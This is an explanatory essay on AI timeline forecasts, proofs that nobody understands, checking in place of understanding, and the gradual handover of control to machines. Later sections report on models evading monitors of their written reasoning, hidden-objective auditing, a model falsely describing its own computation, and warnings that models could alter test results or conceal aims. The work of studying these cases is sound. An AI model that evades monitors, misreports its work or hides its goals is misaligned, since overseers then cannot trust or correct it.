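Wording alone can shift the median forecast by decades. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap. The respondents may have pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation", and neither date deserves much trust on its own.

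Other definitions differ in what they require. A system with no body could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but Metaculus' general AI has to assemble a model car. The Institute's definition also covers every profession, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay its date for years after machines had taken over AI research.

Forecasts also depend on when the survey was done. When AI Impacts asked about every task, the median forecast was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey. The 2023 respondents answered before AI agents were doing much of the experimental work at AI companies, so a new survey might well give an even earlier date.

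Forecasters also disagree about whether the feedback compounds. Those who think it does, such as Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project, expect the later milestones to follow soon after the automated researcher, while those who expect diminishing returns may put decades between them. In a 2017 survey of machine learning researchers, 29 percent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent thought the chance about even, and half thought it unlikely. In a more recent survey of 25 AI experts, all but two said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). This doesn't show that they expect one, since someone can think an explosion possible and still give it a low probability.

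Adoption adds a further delay, which many forecasts leave out. The AI Futures Project predicts when a machine will exist, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Scott Alexander, who helped write the group's best-known scenario, treats use as a separate question. Readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, discussed his estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs by 2027. One reader understood his central scenario to be that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argues that even if AI stopped improving, institutions would need more than a decade to absorb what companies have already deployed.

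The delegation scenario requires people to hand over their power grids and hospitals to machines, as well as AI research. An automated researcher in 2027 would therefore not mean that the full scenario arrives that year, although it might make the scenario come sooner by producing machines that are cheaper and easier to adopt.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 and was wrong. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 ends in a few years. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would be available by 2010, and ten years later he forecast human-level AI by 2040. These records are a reason to distrust confident predictions of early dates.

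More recent errors have often been underestimates of progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave 8.6 percent on average and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

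Individual forecasters change their dates considerably. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 in late 2022, though the event he was dating varied. His group then moved its dates later. In January 2026, it expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s, but by April his median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. Anyone planning around one of these dates should expect it to move by several years.

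In the group's "AI 2027" scenario, published in April 2025, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group considered this course of events plausible, but its members' own median forecasts were somewhat later. Early in 2026, the group judged that real progress was about two thirds as fast as in the scenario. By August, its estimate was 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

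These averages hide large differences. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that on the group's own early estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted by then. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. In November, Lifland and his co-authors calculated from METR's report that the boost was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have sped up research that much within the year, but some of the change may be due to better information, because the early figure was the group's own estimate and the later one comes from METR's access to internal data at a single company.

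### Has the singularity begun?

Whether Altman, Musk and Clark were right in 2026 depends on what they meant by "singularity". Altman said in July that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described progress as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. If "singularity" means accelerating change, some evidence supports him. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. But this evidence covers only AI, not technology as a whole. If "singularity" means infinite progress in finite time, as it does for Hutter, Altman's description contradicts his claim, because an exponential curve stays finite at every date and has no special point at which a singularity could begin.

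Musk said that the singularity had arrived. In Vinge's sense, this would be true only if minds smarter than people had begun to drive events. That had not happened by late 2026, since AI companies report that people still set their research priorities and decide which systems to release. The wide spread of forecasts doesn't support the claim either, because experts have long disagreed about the future of AI, and Vinge meant a failure of prediction caused by superhuman intelligence. Musk's statement could be true only under a looser definition, such as a period in which AI changes unusually fast.

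Clark's claim that we are in the early stages of a singularity is the easiest to defend. It is true if a singularity begins once AI noticeably speeds up the research that produces better AI, which METR's findings suggest has happened at Anthropic. But "early stages" also implies that later ones will follow. If the feedback fades, 2026 will have been part of a temporary acceleration. Clark has at least given a figure that people can check, which is the size of the American economy in 2030 under his extreme scenario.

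## When does technology pass beyond human understanding?

People can fail to understand a technology in four different situations.

1. A group understands it, although no one person does. The engineers who design an airliner can explain all of it between them, but each knows only a part.
2. Nobody has looked, but somebody could. In 2014, security researchers found a serious flaw called Heartbleed in encryption software that much of the internet relied on. The code had been public for the whole two years or so that the flaw had been in it.
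3. Understanding would take longer than the technology lasts. Suppose a team needs two years to work out why a machine-designed chip behaves as it does, but the manufacturer replaces the design after six months.
4. No human could understand it, even with unlimited time and help.

Specialisation and neglect are much older than AI, and people can remedy them by pooling their knowledge or paying someone to investigate. The delegation scenario differs from these problems only if human understanding comes too late or is impossible.

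However, technology that people neglect to study can begin to change faster than they can study it. A programmer could still read most of the machine-written code that nobody reviews today. In the chip example, four teams that started six months apart could explain every design, but each explanation would arrive 18 months after the design was replaced. If the machines then doubled their rate of new designs every year, the manufacturer would have to double its number of teams every year and would soon run out of engineers. This could happen without the superhuman minds on which Vinge bases his limit of prediction.

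### Opacity and entanglement

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys described a related problem. He called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to trust the result. The process is "essentially" opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. A weather model, for example, performs far more calculations than anyone could follow in a lifetime.

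Ordinary opacity can occur in all four situations because it depends on the person and the date. Essential opacity to every human is the fourth situation, but whether a process fits that description depends heavily on which of its steps count as relevant. Multiplying two numbers of a million digits each by the school method takes a trillion single-digit multiplications, which nobody could check by hand, yet anyone who has learned the method knows why it gives the right answer. A long computation prevents understanding only if people can't find a shorter account of why it works.

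In *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998), the computer scientist Danny Hillis described evolving programs that sort numbers. A computer generated random programs, kept the ones that sorted best, and recombined and altered them over many generations. The final programs worked well, but when Hillis read their instructions, he could find no explanation of how they worked that was simpler than the instructions themselves.

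In a 2016 essay, *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, Hillis extended this to technology in general. Engineers traditionally understand a machine by dividing it into parts that affect each other in a few known ways. He argued that our technology has become too entangled for this, so we now bargain with it and guide it, much as people once dealt with nature.

Hillis's claim is too strong for most engineered systems. When a blackout cut off about 50 million people in North America in August 2003, investigators traced it within months to causes that included overgrown trees and a software fault that had disabled an alarm in Ohio. The grid's entanglement made the failure hard to foresee, but investigators could still explain it. The claim fits evolved and trained programs better, because no engineer divided them into parts.

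### From the four-colour theorem to Lean

Mathematics is a good place to test how far checking a result can be separated from understanding it, because a proof traditionally provided both. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. They showed that this map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used over 1,000 hours of computer time to show that none could occur in a smallest such map, because a four-colouring of a smaller map could always be turned into a four-colouring of the whole.

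Mathematicians understood the strategy behind the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, but nobody could check all the cases by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the theorem therefore rested partly on something like experimental evidence. In 2005, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier used a proof-checking program to verify the entire argument, including the parts people had done by hand. Doubts about the proof largely disappeared, but nobody had found a short reason why four colours are enough for any map.

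Most recent AI work uses a similar program called Lean. An author writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, that nearly every paper came from a single prompt, and that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

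A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further papers had used. The company also corrected 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors.

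Poor writing made the manuscripts harder to judge. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. His difficulty is weak evidence that the mathematics is beyond people, since a clearer version might be easy to follow. Reading time is the larger problem. At two weeks per manuscript, a specialist would need about 28 years to read all 722, although many overlap.

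### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean can't determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes this in Lean but defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. The statement still looks like Goldbach's, but Lean would accept a trivial proof of it, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number.

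*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that Buzzard published in November 2026 to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The first is whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the one in ordinary mathematical language. The others are whether Lean can process the code without errors, whether the code really establishes that theorem, and whether it takes advantage of a kernel bug. Programs can help with the last three, but someone who knows the subject has to answer the first.

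A valid Lean proof can also accompany a faulty written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The bad proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression is 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might then trust the bad original.

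Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's best-known result at the time, a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down within a finite time. At one point, the paper gives a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem may therefore be proved even if the text people would read to understand it contains mistakes.

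### A proof that nobody has read

The gap between checking and understanding grew much wider on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper.

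The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. Other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, so the code had not proved something easier under the same name. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

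As of early December, no human fully understood the proof, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had chosen the general approach but said he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer was much pickier than he was. He expected the proof to satisfy him too, but only after he had worked to understand it.

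That work could take a long time. Alpöge first said the written argument was over 250,000 pages long, then called the figure a joke. Landymore (2026) puts it at 60,000 in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One person reading ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 24 years to read that many. A hundred people could split the pages and finish in about three months, but each would know only a hundredth of the argument, and they would still have to combine what they had learned.

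The length alone does not show that the proof is incomprehensible. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude agents also wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Wiles could cite earlier work that the agents had to spell out, but specialists understand his argument even though its formal version is enormous. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge expects his own proof to become massively shorter. For now, it is best described as a proof that people have not had time to study.

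Formal checking can even help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze was unsure whether one of his proofs was correct, so he asked Lean's users to check it. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), they verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Lean can show exactly which assumptions a step needs, so people can remove the others and see whether the argument still works.

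For the Riemann hypothesis, most of the value lies in that further work. Mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains that they hoped a proof would reveal ideas they could use elsewhere. The certificate removes a small doubt about the answer but doesn't supply those ideas.

Secrecy can prevent understanding too. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders can't tell how difficult the argument is.

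### Chips that engineers can't explain

Engineers often need a device to work more than they need to understand why it works. In December 2024, a group led by Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University published a method for designing wireless chips with machine learning. These chips contain metal patterns that guide and filter high-frequency signals. Engineers normally build the patterns from shapes whose behaviour they know. Sengupta's group instead divided the surface into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 20-by-20 grid allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns.

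The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would affect signals. A search program then used the predictions to look for patterns with the required behaviour. This took hours instead of weeks and produced irregular shapes that looked almost random. Sengupta said that people could not really understand these shapes but that the shapes could work better than conventional ones. He also said the system sometimes produced designs that did not work, which people had to correct.

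The physics of these chips is well known, so an engineer can check any pattern herself by simulating its signals, building the chip and measuring it. But she can't say what each part of the pattern is for, the way she could with a coil or a straight line. If a customer wants a slightly different frequency, she may need the machine to search again because she doesn't know which squares to change.

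### Checking in place of understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They could rely on it because they could see its effects in patients. Defenders of fast automated research can make the same argument about technology in general. Checking a result is often much easier than finding or explaining it, so machines could develop technology far beyond human understanding as long as everything they produced passed a check that people trusted. Society would then depend, with good reason, on technology that nobody understood.

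People can fully check the type of sorter that Hillis evolved without understanding why it works. It sorts 16 numbers through a fixed series of steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. According to a theorem, any such sorter that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort every sequence of numbers. With 16 inputs there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such sequences of zeros and ones, so a computer can test them all in moments.

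Few technologies have a goal as easy to state. Suppose a city asks a machine to design a cheap water treatment process that removes 40 listed pollutants. The process passes all 40 tests but creates a harmful by-product that isn't on the list. A chemist who understood the reactions might have predicted the by-product, but checking the list would not reveal it. Lean also checks only what has been stated, but mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge proved it. No comparable statement exists for "safe water" or "a well-run hospital".

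Even with a clear goal, tests can miss faults that depend on unusual conditions. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit performed worse when he disabled certain parts that had no wired connection to the rest, and when he moved it to another area of the same chip. The design depended on physical details of one piece of silicon, and tests on that piece alone could not reveal this dependence.

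Rare faults also take a long time to detect. If a system has a constant failure rate and runs for n hours without failing, we can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 3/n times per hour. To show by testing that a power station's control system fails less than once in ten million hours, a company would have to run it for 30 million hours without a failure. With 1,000 copies running continuously, that takes almost three and a half years. If a new design replaced the system every six months, the company could at best rule out failure rates above one in about 1.5 million hours. Engineers who understand a system can rule out some faults by calculation instead.

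The checker may also be a machine that people have to trust. Programmers have rewritten Lean's kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Other parts of Lean can still go wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in a function that cuts out part of a text. Lean's logical rules gave an empty text, but the compiled program gave the whole text. The company used this to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so it could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug was outside the kernel, and developers fixed it within days. The trick also relied on an extra axiom that Lean lists on request.

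AI reviewers are much harder to trust than Lean because they have no small kernel that guarantees their verdicts. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model could alter test results or introduce vulnerabilities into research software in ways that might look like ordinary work. A second copy of the same model may miss whatever the first missed.

### Helping people to judge

People can sometimes use AI to judge work they could not have done. One method is debate, in which two AI models defend different answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories the judges could not read. The models could quote passages, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer 88 percent of the time, compared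 with 60 percent without help.

Overseeing a machine becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker AI models try to oversee stronger ones in several games. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven. At that gap, the overseer succeeded 52 percent of the time in a debate game but only 10 percent when it had to find a hidden weakness in code. All the players were models, so the figures do not apply directly to people, but they suggest that success depends heavily on the kind of work.

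A case from November 2026 shows how useful AI can be for finding errors. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Torres notes, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. A specialist can check one alleged error without mastering all 940 pages. But if the models had found nothing, the proof could still have been wrong.

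### Reading the machine

Interpretability researchers try to understand neural networks by studying their internal workings. Erden points out that a network's lack of readable parts also makes it hard to modify one component or connect it to a human-written program. If researchers could identify the parts and explain what each one does, they could check a network's reasoning and learn from it.

Anthropic made some progress in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers approximated a model with a more readable network whose components often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "Texas", and traced how these influenced one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation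 was false, so asking a machine how it works can't replace examining its internal computation. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Another Anthropic study from 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether such access is useful in practice. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the only team without access to the model's internals and training data failed. The result supports giving auditors full access, although it doesn't show how much access to the internals helped compared with access to the data.

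Machines can also hold knowledge that people can learn. In a 2025 paper on AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself by playing, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted concepts from the network that were missing from a large collection of human games. They showed examples to four top grandmasters, all of whom then did better on new positions of the same kind. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported a similar success with a model that had learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The company found that the model relied largely on the lengths of the fragments, a signal that doctors could look for directly. In both cases, people had not known what to look for. Nobody has shown that any existing technology is beyond all human understanding, and failing to find an explanation for one would not prove that it is.

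Reading what a model writes while it works is easier than reading its network, but the written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Mowshowitz expects that monitoring the reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most.

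Understanding a technology too late is therefore a more immediate problem than never being able to understand it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the pathways they could see, even for a prompt of tens of words. Nobody can yet explain a leading model in the two months that separated GPT-6 Astra from its successor, although some findings about one model will carry over to the next and AI can help with the analysis.

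## Could people refuse the handover or reverse it?

People can stop using a technology they don't understand if they can manage without it. The best-known argument that they will lose this choice comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The Washington Post published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in 1995. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read a passage from it in a book by Kurzweil. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

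The passage makes its case in four steps:

1. Computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people.
2. People let the machines make more and more of their decisions, because the results are better.
3. Society becomes so complex that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running.
4. People depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide, so the machines are in effective control.

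In this account, people lose power gradually, without choosing to surrender it or having machines seize it. Danny Hillis, whose evolved sorting programs came up in the previous section, told Joy that the changes in Kurzweil's scenario, where people merge with robots, would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This would not work as a reply to Kaczynski, because a gradual change that people get used to is exactly what he feared.

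### Dependence and control

Kaczynski assumes more in his first step than his argument needs. A power company will hand over its scheduling if machines are better at scheduling, even if they are bad at medicine. But the company can easily misjudge whether machines are better. Suppose a scheduling program saves 1 million dollars every year but causes a blackout once in twenty years that costs 50 million. Over twenty years, the company loses 30 million by using the program, but in 19 of those years its managers see only the savings.

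People also sometimes refuse to delegate even when it would help them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Laws can also prevent a full handover. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a typical flight, but American rules still require at least two pilots.

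Complexity grows in the third step partly because engineers choose, when it brings an advantage, to build things that only a machine can run. The F-16 fighter, for example, is deliberately unstable so that it can turn quickly. Its computers correct its attitude many times a second, which no pilot could do, so switching them off in flight would destroy the aircraft.

The F-16 also shows that people can depend on a technology without being controlled by it. The pilot can't fly without the computers, but they keep the aircraft on whatever course the pilot chooses. Kaczynski treats dependence and control as the same in his fourth step. Machines are in control only if people have also lost the ability to set the machines' goals, or to notice and correct a departure from those goals.

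People can replace one system at a time instead of turning everything off at once. A city that distrusts its traffic system can go back to last year's version or buy a rival's while its other technology keeps running. It loses this option if every supplier builds on the same AI model, because the alternatives then share the same flaw, or if many other systems can't work without the suspect one.

If the machines do follow instructions, whoever gives them has control. Kaczynski expected that in this case a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work.

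Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could lose their independence even to machines that act in their best interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't. Once machines reliably make better decisions, a person can either insist on deciding and get a worse outcome, or let the machine decide. Krook also expects institutions to favour machine decisions, and people's judgement to weaken from disuse.

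His argument works best for choices with an agreed measure of success, such as which of two drugs lowers blood pressure more. It is weaker for choices such as whom to marry, where part of what people want is to choose for themselves. People kept playing chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but nobody loses a job for playing worse than a computer. A company that insists on human decisions, however, may lose its customers.

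### The pressure from rivals

Suppose two AI companies each require a person to approve every change that agents make to their training code, and each earns 10 billion dollars a year. If only one drops the requirement, it releases better models sooner and earns 14 billion, while its rival earns 5 billion. If both drop it, neither gains a lead, and accidents reduce each company's earnings to 9 billion. Each company therefore earns more by dropping the requirement, whatever the other does, but both earn less than if they had both kept it. A fine of 5 billion for dropping the requirement would reverse the choice, because a company that dropped it would then earn 9 billion instead of 10 if its rival kept the requirement, and 4 billion instead of 5 if its rival dropped it too.

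Anthropic described similar pressure in the 2026 prospectus for its share sale. It warned that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. It also warned that the wider industry may not take similar precautions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company called a constant, overlapping series of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" in a draft described by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

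The pressure is partly financial. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by about four months on average. If the downloadable models kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up with a company that stopped improving its own for four months. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least 417 billion dollars for chips and servers, whether or not business is good. That is nearly 13 years of sales at its pace in the first half of 2026.

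The revenue figure doesn't show how many customers Anthropic would lose by slowing down. Many may switch to each new model just because it is available, and would have kept paying for the old one. Anthropic also has a reason to emphasise its rivals' behaviour, since it can use that to justify its own pace. Even so, these admissions are more credible than a blog post because investors could sue Anthropic over them.

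In the filing, Anthropic also warns that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A model that worked against its makers' intentions could therefore undermine the research meant to detect this. Anthropic added that it may become less able to measure how well models follow those intentions, because they have become better at concealing their aims. It also warned that models could pass errors on to later models, and that these errors would be hard to find and repair (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

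In the amended filing that discussed its threshold for accelerated progress, Anthropic said it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new leading models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering changes to its safety policy to keep that control, though it could still change its mind about how much to delegate.

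In June, Anthropic supported a pause in AI development on condition that several well-funded leading laboratories, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. We would expect this from a company in the two-company example, where a rule that binds both companies leaves each better off.

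### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. The later stages can be slow even when invention is fast. Factories, for example, took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric motors.

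Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital program that failed to predict two thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They expect many jobs to shift to controlling AI, which includes deciding what it should do, limiting what it can access and watching for failures. People would stay in charge of systems that are better than them at particular tasks, much as workers in the Industrial Revolution went from doing manual work to supervising machines.

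They also doubt that competition rewards recklessness, and cite self-driving cars. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, and California suspended the company's permits. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding. If the same happened in the two-company example, a company that dropped human approval would earn less than 10 billion, and the pressure to drop it would disappear.

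A careless company can lose out to competitors in this way only if people can see the harm and trace it to the company. Everyone could see what Cruise's car had done. But if a power company's engineers slowly forget how to run the grid, there is no single event for people to notice, and the company's costs fall.

Recent figures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 percent of companies with over a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of businesses using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months.

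None of these figures measures how much of a company's work machines do, and a company can be "scaling" agents in a single department. AI companies have moved much faster. Claude now writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's new code, up from a few percent before February 2025. Software companies may be exceptional, because agents are good at writing code, their main product, and no regulator has to approve the change.

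Slow adoption gives people time to write rules and notice mistakes, but it doesn't make the handover reversible. Electricity took decades to spread, and no rich country could now do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends more on people staying in control than on adoption being slow, and people can stay in control only if they still have the skills to do so.

### How skills are lost

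The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from aircraft and factories that run continuous processes. Designers automate a job because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators with whatever the designers couldn't automate. This usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People are poorly suited both to monitoring a machine and to taking over from it. According to research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something unusual has gone wrong. If the machine makes decisions because it is better at them, the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular decision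 is right.

Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned to run them by hand. Later operators would lack that experience. The most reliable machines might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely take over in ordinary work.

Some skills survive automation better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Losing mental skills is the greater worry for delegated research,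 because research is mostly mental work.

Doctors may lose a skill within months of starting to use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Doctors there still did many examinations without AI, and the study compared those from the first three months after the introduction with examinations from the three months before it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

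The result is striking because the doctors were experienced, with over 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the study didn't assign patients at random to the two periods, and the doctors' workload had changed. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including 734 with AI. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the earlier rate. AI should have raised that rate, so more hurried examinations or healthier patients may explain part of the fall.

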